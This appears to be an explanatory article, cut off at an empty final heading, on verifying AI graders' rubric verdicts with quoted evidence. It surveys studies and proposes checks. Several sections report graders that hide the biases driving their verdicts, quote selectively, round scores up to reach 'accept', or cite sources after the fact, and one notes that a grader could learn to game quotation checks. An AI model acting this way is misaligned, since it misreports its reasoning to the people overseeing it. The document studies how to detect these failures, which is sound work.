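The warning about the incomplete record restored most of the catches for three of the graders, but it also led to wrong objections. With the incomplete record and no warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 never objected to a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the warning, Gemini wrongly objected to 6 of 48 such documents and GPT-5.5 to 8, about as many as when they had no record.

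### Why a grader's failure rate may differ

Graders have an advantage over the models in the clinical study because they usually have less to support. The ambulance criterion, written as a full statement, has 17 words and concerns a single requirement. In the clinical study, almost every model did best on sentences of under 25 words. However, Claude Opus 5 still failed to fully support about 41% of its short sentences, so narrow criteria will not remove the problem.

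A grader has to decide every criterion in the rubric, including those the text never addresses, whereas a model answering a question can leave out claims for which it has no evidence. The clinical prompt also told models to say when they found no guidance. If a grader's output format requires a quotation for every criterion, the grader may offer an irrelevant passage or invent one. The prompt for Hong and colleagues' grader asks for a fixed number of quotations for each quality it scores, although it also tells the grader to lower its confidence when evidence is weak.

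The length of the text probably matters too. The clinical models read a few sections of well-edited prose, while a grader may have to search an entire coding transcript. Having the right text in the prompt helps. Walters and colleagues tested models on 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the correct page among search results, but none when the page was in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 cases to 8. But these pages were much shorter than a typical coding transcript, where a grader might still overlook a passage.

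Student essays and chat messages contain spelling mistakes, which a grader may correct while copying. If a student writes "recieve" and the grader quotes it as "receive", the quotation no longer matches exactly. Guidelines rarely contain such mistakes, so match rates for essays may be lower than those in the clinical study.

The clinical experiment showed that a grader's prompt can have a large effect. Hong and colleagues ask for short, verbatim quotations, much as the original clinical prompt did. It would be better to ask for the shortest passage that contains every condition in the criterion.

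The choice of model mainly affects how accurately quotations are copied. Developers often use small, cheap models as graders because they need many verdicts, and the three models that copied worst in the clinical study were all small. But a larger model does not necessarily choose better evidence. GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on full support, and both scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.

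A grader may also fail more often if it decides on a verdict before looking for evidence. When no passage fits, it can still return a weak quotation instead of reconsidering. The prompt also required the clinical models to write each claim before its quotation. The study did not test the reverse order, so it is unclear from its figures whether asking for the quotation first would help.

With so many differences, a developer can't assume that another system's failure rate applies to their own. Measuring their own rate is fairly easy, but the sample must be large enough. If 12 of 200 randomly chosen quotations fail, the observed rate is 6%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 10%. The developer should count missing and insufficient quotations separately, since they need different remedies.

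The measurement also needs repeating when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. An upgrade could also change how a grader quotes, and a developer who tracked only the scores would not notice.

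## Criteria that no short quotation can settle

Better prompts and models can improve quotations only where a suitable passage exists, and for some criteria there is none. For example, the chest-pain reply meets the criterion "Never recommends driving to hospital", and a grader might quote "Do not drive yourself to hospital" as evidence. But a longer reply could contain the same sentence and then add, "If no ambulance is free, drive yourself." That reply would fail the criterion, even though a grader could use the same quotation to support a pass.

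What one passage can prove depends on the kind of criterion:

| Kind | Example | One passage can prove | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Tells the user to call an ambulance | That the reply does so | Whether a reply without such a quotation fails to do so |
| Absence | Never recommends driving to hospital | That the reply breaks the rule | Whether the reply keeps to it throughout |
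| Count | Names exactly three warning signs | That the reply names the signs quoted | Whether it names others |
| Order | Recommends an ambulance before discussing causes | Where one topic comes up | Whether the other came up earlier |
| Whole-text quality | Keeps a calm tone throughout | The tone at one point | The tone everywhere else |
| Intention | The user is putting off the call because of the cost | What the user wrote | Why the user is waiting |

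### Why one passage can refute but not confirm

*ClaimReceipt* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims about AI agents' transactions, defines sufficient evidence in a way that explains this difference. Applied to grading, let E(x) be the evidence that a grader keeps from text x, and let c(x) be the correct verdict on a criterion. The evidence is sufficient if this holds for every pair of texts x and y:

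> if E(x) = E(y), then c(x) = c(y)

Evidence is sufficient only if any two texts that yield it deserve the same verdict. The two replies about driving yield the same quotation but deserve different verdicts, so the quotation is insufficient. Quoting more sentences doesn't help, because the forbidden advice could still be in whatever the grader left out. But a sentence that clearly recommends driving is enough for "not met", whatever the rest of the reply contains.

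For a presence criterion, no single sentence can establish "not met", although one containing the five-minute advice can establish "met". The fifteen-minute sentence supported "not met" in the original example only because the reply has three sentences and a reviewer can see them all. In a long reply, the five-minute advice might be somewhere else.

A rubric's author can at least word the criteria consistently. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, words its negative criteria as faults, so "met" means the fault is present and the answer loses points. If a rubric words its negative criteria this way, as in "Recommends driving to hospital", software can require a quotation for every "met" verdict. The drawback is that "met" now sometimes lowers the score. The *LexRubric* prompt explains this at length, presumably to stop graders from getting it backwards. Rewording also doesn't help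 with "not met" verdicts, which still depend on a search that found nothing.

How much that gap matters depends on which mistakes a grader tends to make. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Most of its mistakes were therefore probably wrong "met" verdicts, which a quotation check could catch. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake when Peng and colleagues had it grade coding transcripts. It often treated a step as required when the step was optional or its condition never arose. This leads to wrong "not met" verdicts, for which there may be nothing to quote.

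### Recording where the grader looked

If a grader found nothing, a reviewer needs to know what it searched. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, sets conditions for concluding from a log that an agent did not fulfil an obligation. A program checks that the search covered the entire log supplied, that every page has one negative review, and that the log contains a deadline. A positive finding on any page or an incomplete or uncertain search blocks the conclusion.

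A grader could follow a similar procedure for "Never recommends driving to hospital":

1. The software numbers the chatbot's messages.
2. The grader answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each message, and quotes the advice for every "yes".
3. A program confirms that each message has exactly one answer.
4. The criterion is met only if every answer is "no".

An "unclear" has to block the verdict because the message might contain the forbidden advice. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) likewise rules out concluding that no record satisfies a requirement while even one unresolved record might. It also distinguishes finding nothing in the records retrieved from finding nothing in a collection known to be complete. For example, a grader that retrieves only the ten messages most similar to the word "driving" could miss "take your own car".

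A complete list shows that the grader answered for every message, but not that it read each one carefully. A reviewer can test this by checking a random sample of the "no" answers. Judging messages separately also risks missing harm that depends on context. If the user asks "Should I drive?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, that's fine", the reply looks harmless by itself, so the grader should also see the preceding messages.

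Asking for an answer about each message may also help the grader notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. A simple line-by-line comparison would solve this task, but three models tested on poems scored between 30% and 74%. The same models scored about 99.5% when they had to find inserted lines from Harry Potter instead. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved results at finding removed lines by 35.7% on average.

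These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current graders. The task also differs from grading, where the criterion specifies what to look for. Still, the placeholder result is a reason to give every item an explicit space in the grader's output instead of asking for a general impression of what is missing.

### Searching for counterexamples

A second model can try to prove the first one wrong. If the first model decides that a reply never recommends driving, the software prompts the second to look for a passage that does, rather than to grade the reply again. Such a passage is easier to verify than a claim that none exists, because it is a short quotation that a program and a person can check quickly.

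A search that finds no counterexample is also informative if the developer knows how often the search finds one that exists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies break the rule by recommending driving, that the search finds 90 of them, and that reviewers discard any false finds. Of the 910 replies left, ten (1.1%) break the rule, compared with 10% of the original 1,000.

The developer can estimate the success rate by planting forbidden advice in replies that people have already checked. The planted sentences need to fit their surroundings because models can easily spot text that doesn't belong, as they did with the Harry Potter lines. Real violations may still be subtler, so the estimate is likely to be too high. Using a different model from the original grader helps, though the two may overlook the same passages.

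### Counting and ordering

Some criteria need a program rather than a better search. Software can reliably count the words in an essay, the tool calls in a transcript, or the links in a report.

Tool use is a good candidate for extraction by a program because some graders are less accurate on it. Peng and colleagues point out that a criterion about tools may require checking every relevant call in a coding transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of only 72.1% on tool use, compared with at least 86% on the other three categories of coding criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, however, did better on tool use than on any other category. A program can extract all the calls and give the grader a short list instead of the whole transcript.

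Graders handle scattered evidence less well when they judge several criteria at once. In tests on a fifth of the benchmark, every model's accuracy on coding transcripts fell, often by more than ten points, when the model judged four or five criteria in one call. On research answers, which are much shorter, the changes were small and mixed.

Other counts require judgment about what to count. A simple program can't recognise a "warning sign" in a medical reply, but a grader can quote each one, and a program can count the quotations. Because the grader may miss some signs, three genuine, relevant quotations about different signs prove "at least three" but not "at most three" or "exactly three". The grader prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes the rule that such phrases are not interchangeable, but it requires only a verdict and one short reason, so a reviewer can't see what the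 grader counted.

A criterion about order also requires showing that something is absent. To show that a reply recommends an ambulance before discussing causes, the grader must quote the recommendation and establish that nothing earlier discusses causes. The reviewer can use message or sentence numbers to see how much earlier text to check. In the chest-pain reply, causes come up in sentence 1 and the ambulance in sentence 2, so the criterion is not met and there is no earlier text to search.

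### When silence is an answer

A grader that finds nothing must choose between "not met" and "cannot tell". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) says a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. An index of all the titles can justify "no". The top 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track if the conference had other tracks.

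The researchers tested three fairly small models on 5,000 artificial examples of this kind, which were questions about documents rather than grading tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of incomplete cases in which the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is the share of complete cases in which it needlessly answered "unknown".

| Model | No special instructions | Rule and step-by-step reasoning | Rule and "unknown" as the default |
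|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% / 21.6% | 27.9% / 4.4% | 13.0% / 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% / 11.8% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 12.1% / 21.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% / 0.9% | 24.8% / 4.9% | 31.0% / 6.8% |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly shifts errors from one kind to the other. That fits the last column, but combining the rule with reasoning reduced both kinds for two of the three models. The hardest cases were those in which the type of source only implied that a list was partial. Even with the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" in 7% to 22% of these cases.

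A grading system can avoid much of this difficulty because its software can usually detect whether it supplied the whole transcript. If part is missing, the system can say so in the prompt and forbid "not met" on presence criteria. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) applies a comparable rule to automated software tests. Under that rule, missing evidence leaves a result unresolved, and absence counts as failure only if the test observed the whole period in which the event could have happened.

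Outside sources need a different rule because they are never complete. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used GPT-4.1 nano to check claims from samples of them against Wikipedia and other websites. The checker could label a claim "refuted" only if a source contradicted it. If the source did not mention the matter, the checker had to label the claim "insufficient". For example, a page that gives 1850 as a school's founding year refutes a claim that it opened in 1920, but if the page only describes the school's art courses, the verdict is "insufficient".

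In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found that 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. Counting silence as refutation would have raised the apparent error rate from 1.2% to almost 32%.

The checker did not always follow the rule. A program searched the explanations of "refuted" verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed 2.3% of those verdicts to "insufficient". A human annotator then reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

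This rule should not apply to the graded text itself. If a complete reply never mentions an ambulance, it does not tell the user to call one, and "not met" is correct. A program that searched for "does not mention" would wrongly change that verdict to "cannot tell". The rule in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, which requires a matching passage for every firm verdict, would also prevent a grader from ever passing "Never recommends driving". The rule should still apply to medical guidelines, because advice that a guideline does not mention may still be correct.

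Developers also have to decide how "cannot tell" affects the score. The software from Rao and Callison-Burch offers four options: skip the criterion, give it zero, give partial credit or count it as failed. Suppose a reply earns 10 points for its ambulance advice, but the grader can't assess a second criterion worth 5. Skipping that criterion gives 10/10, or 1.0, while zero gives 10/15, or 0.67, and half credit gives 0.83. Skipping is the default in most of their experiments, and it is fair when the missing evidence isn't the chatbot's fault. But it can inflate scores if the grader tends to abstain on criteria that the reply would have failed, so the number of skipped criteria should appear beside the score.

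### A checklist for qualities of the whole text

Essay rubrics often ask about organisation, tone or flow, which no single sentence can demonstrate. The most developed attempt to attach evidence to such judgments is RULERS, a three-stage system that Hong and colleagues built for scoring essays, summaries and other texts.

First, a language model converts a human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under qualities such as "evidence" or "organisation". The software stores the checklist with a hash, a short code used to detect any later change. It uses the same version for every text in the task, which prevents the grader from reinterpreting the rubric each time.

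Each item also receives one of four evidence types, which determines what the grader must supply and what a program then checks:

| Evidence type | Typical criteria | What the grader supplies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quotation | A claim, an example, a grammar error | A quotation from a numbered sentence | The program looks for the words in that sentence |
| Span | Coherence, development of an argument | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation | The program looks for the words in that paragraph |
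| Global diagnostic | Tone, creativity, overall flow | A short assessment with supporting passages | The program checks the passages |
| Weakly groundable | Subjective preferences, implicit qualities | A decision without firm textual proof | The system lowers its confidence or alerts a person |

In the second stage, the grader gives each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The software averages these decisions for each quality:

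> share = sum of the decisions ÷ (2 × number of items)

Five items with decisions of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 6/10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third stage adjusts the results to match human marking habits. Using 200 texts that people have scored, a regression model learns to combine the scores for each quality with a few other signals into one number, z. The software then converts z into a final score by rank:

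> final score = F_human⁻¹(F_model(z)), rounded to a permitted score

Here F_model(z) is the share of the 200 texts whose combined number is no higher than z, and F_human⁻¹ returns the human score at the same percentile. For example, a text at the 70th percentile of the combined numbers gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores.

Matching evidence types to criteria is better than requiring one short quotation for every criterion. Hong and colleagues generated the 20-item checklist for ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays, three times. On average, 14 of the items needed span or global evidence. But none of the four evidence types covers absence, so a grader that gives an item 0 has no prescribed way to show that it searched the essay.

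The checks on the broader types are also weak, as the paper's sample essay shows. The grader marks the item on whether the student orders reasons "in a coherent progression" as partly present, and cites a sentence stating that "people should join the Seagoing Cowboys program for a few different reasons". The sentence is in the essay, so it passes the check, but it only introduces the reasons and doesn't show their order. For overall flow, the grader judges that the essay has a clear structure but progresses in a formulaic way. The program can confirm that the two phrases cited from the introduction and conclusion are in the essay, but not that the progression is formulaic.

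Hong and colleagues report no overall pass rate for these checks, but all eight items of evidence for the sample essay pass. One of the eight is a general remark about readability with no quotation to check, so the perfect result depends partly on counting that remark as a pass.

A reader also can't derive the final score from the quoted evidence. The sample essay's four qualities score 4, 4, 3 and 3, which average 3.5. A regression model then adjusts the result to 4, using signals including the essay's length and the grader's confidence. Genuine quotations for the separate decisions would therefore give a student only part of the reason the essay got a 4.

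### What the evidence step added

On essays, RULERS agreed with human scores much better than simpler methods did. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, its agreement on ASAP 2.0 was 0.708, compared with 0.458 when the model just read the rubric and gave a score. Applying RULERS' score adjustment to those simple scores raised their agreement only to 0.541. The comparison isn't quite equal, because RULERS could use essay length and several other signals in its adjustment, while the simple method had only its final score.

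The table gives the full results of the test that removed the evidence step, as agreement with human scores and its standard error:

| Dataset | With evidence | Without evidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, student essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.025 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.020 |
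| WebNLG, texts generated from data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 | 0.052 |

If the two scores in each row are independent, the largest drop is only 1.2 times its standard error and the other drops are smaller than their standard errors, so the evidence step may not have helped. The real uncertainty may be lower because the same texts were scored both ways, so a direct test of the differences would have been more informative.

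Another limitation is that this test used only GPT-4o mini, and the wider study used GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. A current model may gain less from the evidence step because it already reads the essay carefully, or more because it chooses better passages.

### Claims that depend on several turns of conversation

Intentions and feelings pose a different problem, because even a reviewer who reads the whole text may have to guess at them. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a product that analyses conversations between companies and their customers. Their AI judges check single-sentence claims about a conversation rather than rubric criteria, but a grader's finding about a transcript is much the same kind of claim.

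One claim is that a customer chose a dental plan because it covered a specific dentist. The customer mentions wanting to use that dentist and later asks to switch to the plan. Neither message alone is enough to support the claim, and no message gives the dentist as the reason for the switch.

The researchers wrote a procedure for judging such claims:

1. Break the claim into small parts.
2. Look for explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist.
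3. Accept implied evidence for words that interpret the conversation, such as "chose".
4. Check the relation between the parts separately, in this case whether the dentist was the reason for the choice.

A claim passes only if every part does. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.28 without this guidance and 0.58 with it. Their agreement rose to 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way. These were 31 claims about feelings and 53 about relations such as cause, and removing them left 410 in the benchmark. In one excluded case, a customer was concerned about a card that hadn't arrived, and annotators disagreed about whether that amounted to frustration.

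The best AI judge, OpenAI's o1, had an F1 score of 0.86 at detecting false claims in the remaining set. o1 is now old, and newer models may do better. But the score covers only claims on which people could agree, so it doesn't measure how well a judge would handle the other 84. The procedure raised GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.82 to 0.76.

When no short quotation can settle a criterion, the grader's record should contain a quotation for each turn and a separate line for the inference that connects them. A program can verify the quotations so that a reviewer can concentrate on the inference. If trained people disagree about the inference, the rubric's author can replace the criterion with one about visible behaviour. For example, "The customer is frustrated" could become "The customer complains about the delay", which a single quotation can usually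 settle.

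## Quotations chosen after the verdict

For many criteria, a single quotation can settle the verdict, but the grader may have picked it to fit a verdict it had already reached. In selective quotation, the grader quotes a passage that favours its verdict and omits one that counts against it. In after-the-fact quotation, it reaches the verdict for some other reason and then looks for a passage to support it.

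Both kinds can pass the matching check and the support check. If a reply gives both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute advice, a grader can mark the ambulance criterion as met and quote only the five-minute sentence. Neither check covers the fifteen-minute sentence, so the selective quotation passes.

Suppose another reply contains only the five-minute sentence, and a note in the grader's prompt says a cardiologist wrote the reply. This grader passes every reply with such a note, so it passes this one and then quotes the five-minute sentence as evidence. The quotation passes both checks, and the verdict is correct. But the grader will also pass any other reply with such a note, whatever time limit it gives.

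### Removing the passage, and grading it alone

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the words behind their decisions, includes two tests of whether a passage influenced a decision. The first removes the passage and runs the model again, and the second gives the model nothing but the passage. For a grader, let p(v, x) be the probability that it assigns to its original verdict v when it reads text x, and let q be the quotation:

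> comprehensiveness = p(v, x) − p(v, x without q)
> sufficiency = p(v, x) − p(v, q alone)

A high comprehensiveness score suggests that the verdict depended on the passage. A negative score means that the grader became more confident without the passage it quoted, which is hard to explain if the passage was its reason. By contrast, a sufficiency score near zero means that the passage alone produces almost the same confidence as the full input. Sufficiency here describes the grader's behaviour, not whether the passage entails the verdict. If a grader doesn't report probabilities, a developer can run it 20 times on each version and use the share of runs that return the original verdict in place of a probability.

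Here are invented results for two graders that both mark a reply as met and quote its only five-minute sentence:

| Grader | Whole reply | Quotation removed | Quotation alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Grader A seems to have relied on the sentence. Grader B still passes the reply after the required advice is removed, so its verdict must be based on something else, such as the note about the cardiologist.

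The scores need a baseline, because deleting any words can lower a model's confidence. On film reviews in *ERASER*, deleting the words that one method ranked as most important lowered confidence by 0.187 on average, while deleting randomly ranked words lowered it by 0.058. With a grader, the developer can compare the effect of deleting the quotation with the effect of deleting another sentence of similar length.

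Both tests can give misleading results when evidence is redundant. If a reply gives the five-minute advice twice, removing one copy may lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.89, even if the grader relied on that copy. Removing every supporting passage avoids this problem, but the result then no longer measures the effect of the particular quotation. The second test can overstate the quotation's influence. The quoted copy alone may produce a probability of 0.85 even if the grader used the other one, because the test shows only that a passage can produce the verdict.

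The grader may also change its verdict because the edit left the text unnatural. A lone sentence doesn't look like a chatbot's reply, and a program with a missing line may not run. A smaller edit, such as changing "five" to "fifteen", keeps the reply fluent while making it deserve the opposite verdict.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on medical conversations in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each of 493 criteria, a language model wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the grader changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one chatbot's replies and 32.2% for another's. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and another small model wrote the reversed versions, so some pairs may not have been true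 opposites. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current graders, but the test would work on any of them.

Another option is to replace the evidence instead of deleting it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their fact-checking models 300 claims with evidence written for other claims, so the models should have declined to decide. The smaller model still reached a verdict on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts (33 and 17) matched the ones the model had given with the right evidence, and most were correct. The models therefore probably used background knowledge or clues in the claims. Given the right evidence, they could have supported those verdicts with good quotations that they hadn't needed to reach them.

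### Evidence that the output did not depend on

Much of the research on this problem is about systems that answer questions and cite sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had used the document.

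To look for such cases, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by the model Command R+, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited. They conclude that the model often cites documents whose wording matches its answer instead of the documents it used.

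Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a comparison with unaltered documents. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead. When they altered relevant but uncited documents, the model switched its citation to the altered document for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

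These figures may overstate the problem. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered document contains the words, so a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

A grader's explanation can also leave out what caused its verdict. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased language models towards particular answers and found that the models justified those answers in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a similar test on graders that choose the better of two texts. They added a label to each text saying when it was written or who wrote it, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini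 2.5 Flash, the difference was 16 percentage points.

A date could be a fair reason to distrust a factual answer, but neither grader ever mentioned a label in its justification. They wrote instead about qualities such as clarity and completeness, which are easy to support with a genuine quotation.

A later study with more graders, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026)*, found that they mentioned such labels in about 10% of justifications for explanatory answers and 2% for stories. A few graders also mentioned ethnicity labels that had no consistent effect on their verdicts, so a stated reason may not have influenced the verdict. Earlier research had largely overlooked whether graders' explanations were faithful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)* reviews studies in which writing explanations brought graders' scores closer to human ones, and notes that none tested this.

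*Cherry-pick Override* provides evidence that newer models judge selectively. It tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 150 claims that the dataset labels as having evidence both for and against them. The models had instructions to answer "conflicting" in such cases, but they gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model whether there was evidence both for and against the claim, and required a quotation for each side. Two models answered reliably enough to analyse, and they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had returned a one-sided verdict. The error rates are uncertain because no one has independently confirmed the dataset's labels. Still, a model may ignore a contrary passage when choosing a verdict even if it can quote that passage when asked.

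### Findings that do not affect the score

A grader can also report a serious fault and then give a score that doesn't reflect it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found this in an AI auditor that reviews structured records of research projects. The auditor lists faults with verbatim evidence, rates their severity, and scores six qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers planted five faults in each of 23 records. One fault was a claim recommending an approach that the project's own history listed as a dead end.

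The auditor found that fault in all 23 records and called it critical in 22. The scoring scheme requires a 1 or 2 for such a contradiction, but the auditor gave a 3 or 4 in all 22 cases. It also rounded its overall average up in 17 of the 23 records, just enough to reach the threshold for "accept". Checking the quotations would not have exposed either problem, because the auditor made both errors in scoring, after it had found the evidence.

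Liu and colleagues propose that the model produce only the findings and that a program compute the verdict. For the ambulance criterion, the grader would record a time limit of fifteen minutes, and the program would compare it with five and return "not met". A similar method works for grades. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, uses fixed bands to convert each measurement into a severity from 0 to 5. The worst severity in a group of checks determines the group's grade, so a critical finding can't be averaged away. A separate flag records whether the problem is isolated or widespread.

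However, a program can't penalise a fault that the model missed. The auditor overlooked 18 of 23 planted experiments that were not linked to any real claim. The model also judges how severe each fault is, so a model biased towards accepting can call a critical fault minor.

Fixed rules can also be too crude. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of three models was right on 78% of the claims with one-sided evidence. When a rule computed the verdict from labelled evidence instead, accuracy fell to 39%, because the rule had no way to weigh the parts of a claim by importance. Using the rule only to veto the panel's verdicts worked better. It cut one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence from 18.7% to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 65%.

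Computing the verdict therefore makes most sense for narrow yes-or-no criteria, which leave little to weigh. For broader judgments, the program could compare its result with the model's score and send cases with large differences to a reviewer.

### Whether it matters how the grader found the quotation

One view is that a good quotation justifies a verdict however the grader chose it. A mathematician may guess a theorem before proving it, and the guess doesn't make the proof weaker. If a reply has to tell the user to call an ambulance after five minutes, and it contains a sentence that clearly does so, the grader's private reasons seem irrelevant.

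This argument works only if nothing elsewhere in the text could change the verdict. One passage can settle the verdict when a reply clearly breaks a rule, for example, but not for the reply that gives both time limits or for any criterion that depends on the whole text. The argument therefore justifies accepting some quotations chosen after the verdict, but not selective ones, and it applies only to verdicts whose quotations someone has checked.

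An auditor who checks a random sample of verdicts can learn much about whether to trust the rest without knowing why the grader reached them. If four of 200 verdicts sampled from 10,000 are wrong, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 1% and 5%. This partly answers the opposing view that auditors need to know the grader's reasons to decide whether to trust the 9,800 verdicts they haven't read.

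That estimate applies only to texts like those in the sample. A grader that rejects short replies may do well while short replies are usually bad, then fail when a new chatbot writes short, good ones. Similarly, the graders that Shah and colleagues tested relied on an incomplete record of replaced documents, even when its wording was accurate and stated only that no replacement was listed. A sample graded with a complete record would not have revealed this weakness. Knowing what a grader bases its verdicts on is therefore most useful when conditions change.

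Quotations and explanations may not supply this knowledge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why a system denied a request when there were several reasons for the denial. An explanation may name a true reason even though fixing that problem would not change the decision, because another reason remains.

Three AI judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high rating for giving correct reasons. But these ratings ranked an explanation that would lead to a successful request above one that wouldn't only 56% to 62% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers asked directly whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 97%, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67%.

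An auditor who wants to know what influences a grader's verdicts therefore needs to run experiments, such as swapping author labels or changing the time limit in a reply. The quotation is enough to settle a dispute about one verdict on a decisive criterion.

### Quoting before deciding

Asking for quotations before the verdict should make it harder for a grader to choose evidence to fit its verdict. The safest way to do this is in two separate steps. The first returns quotations and has no field for a verdict, and the second produces a verdict from those quotations and can't change them.

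Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a version of this on five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. Most of the tests used two paraphrases with the same content. Labels indicated whether a language model or an older program had written each summary. The researchers first swapped the labels, then revealed the true ones and recorded how often the grader changed its verdict:

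| Method | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 76–85% |
| Consider four named qualities, then decide | 76–82% |
| Write notes with quotations, lock them, then score | 5–22% |

Considering the named qualities first barely helped, so the improvement seems to come from locking the evidence. Part of the effect follows from the design, because a label revealed later can have little influence once the notes are fixed. The graders could also see the labels while writing their notes, which could have influenced what they quoted. A developer should hide such information during both steps. The study gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

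A stricter version gives the second step only the criterion and the quotations. The rest of the text then can't directly influence the decision, but if the first step leaves out the fifteen-minute sentence, the second step can't take it into account.

The first step can reduce this risk by returning the strongest passage for "met" and the strongest for "not met", or "none" for either. A reviewer would then see both sentences from the reply with two time limits. This addresses selective quotation more directly than changing the order, and gives the support checker two passages to test instead of one.

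The grader may still ignore one of them. In *Cherry-pick Override*, listing the evidence for each part of a claim before the verdict reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but it corrected only about half of those verdicts. The models also labelled some one-sided evidence as conflicting. When both passages pass the support check, sending the case to a person is better than letting the grader choose between them.

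Training a grader to produce quotations that pass the checks might not improve its verdicts either. For the reply with two time limits, the grader could quote a real sentence that supports either verdict, so both verdicts would earn the full reward. A grader could also learn to prefer whichever verdict is easier to support with a quotation.

Khan and Bhuyan studied the reverse case, in which developers rewarded three search systems for correct answers. The systems' citations were no more faithful than those of the model the developers started from, and one system's were slightly worse on one dataset. The study could have missed improvements of less than about seven points, but it found no sign that rewarding one skill improves the other. A developer who rewards good quotations therefore still has to compare the verdicts with human labels.

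## How much reviewing the checks save

An automatic check can save a reviewer time by finding the quoted passage, judging whether it supports the verdict, or choosing which verdicts the reviewer should read. Finding the passage takes only a text search. The other two tasks rely on predictions, so they may let some errors through.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which introduced the question-answering system GopherCite, split the work similarly. Software confirmed that each quotation was verbatim, and people judged whether it supported the answer.

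### An estimate of audit time

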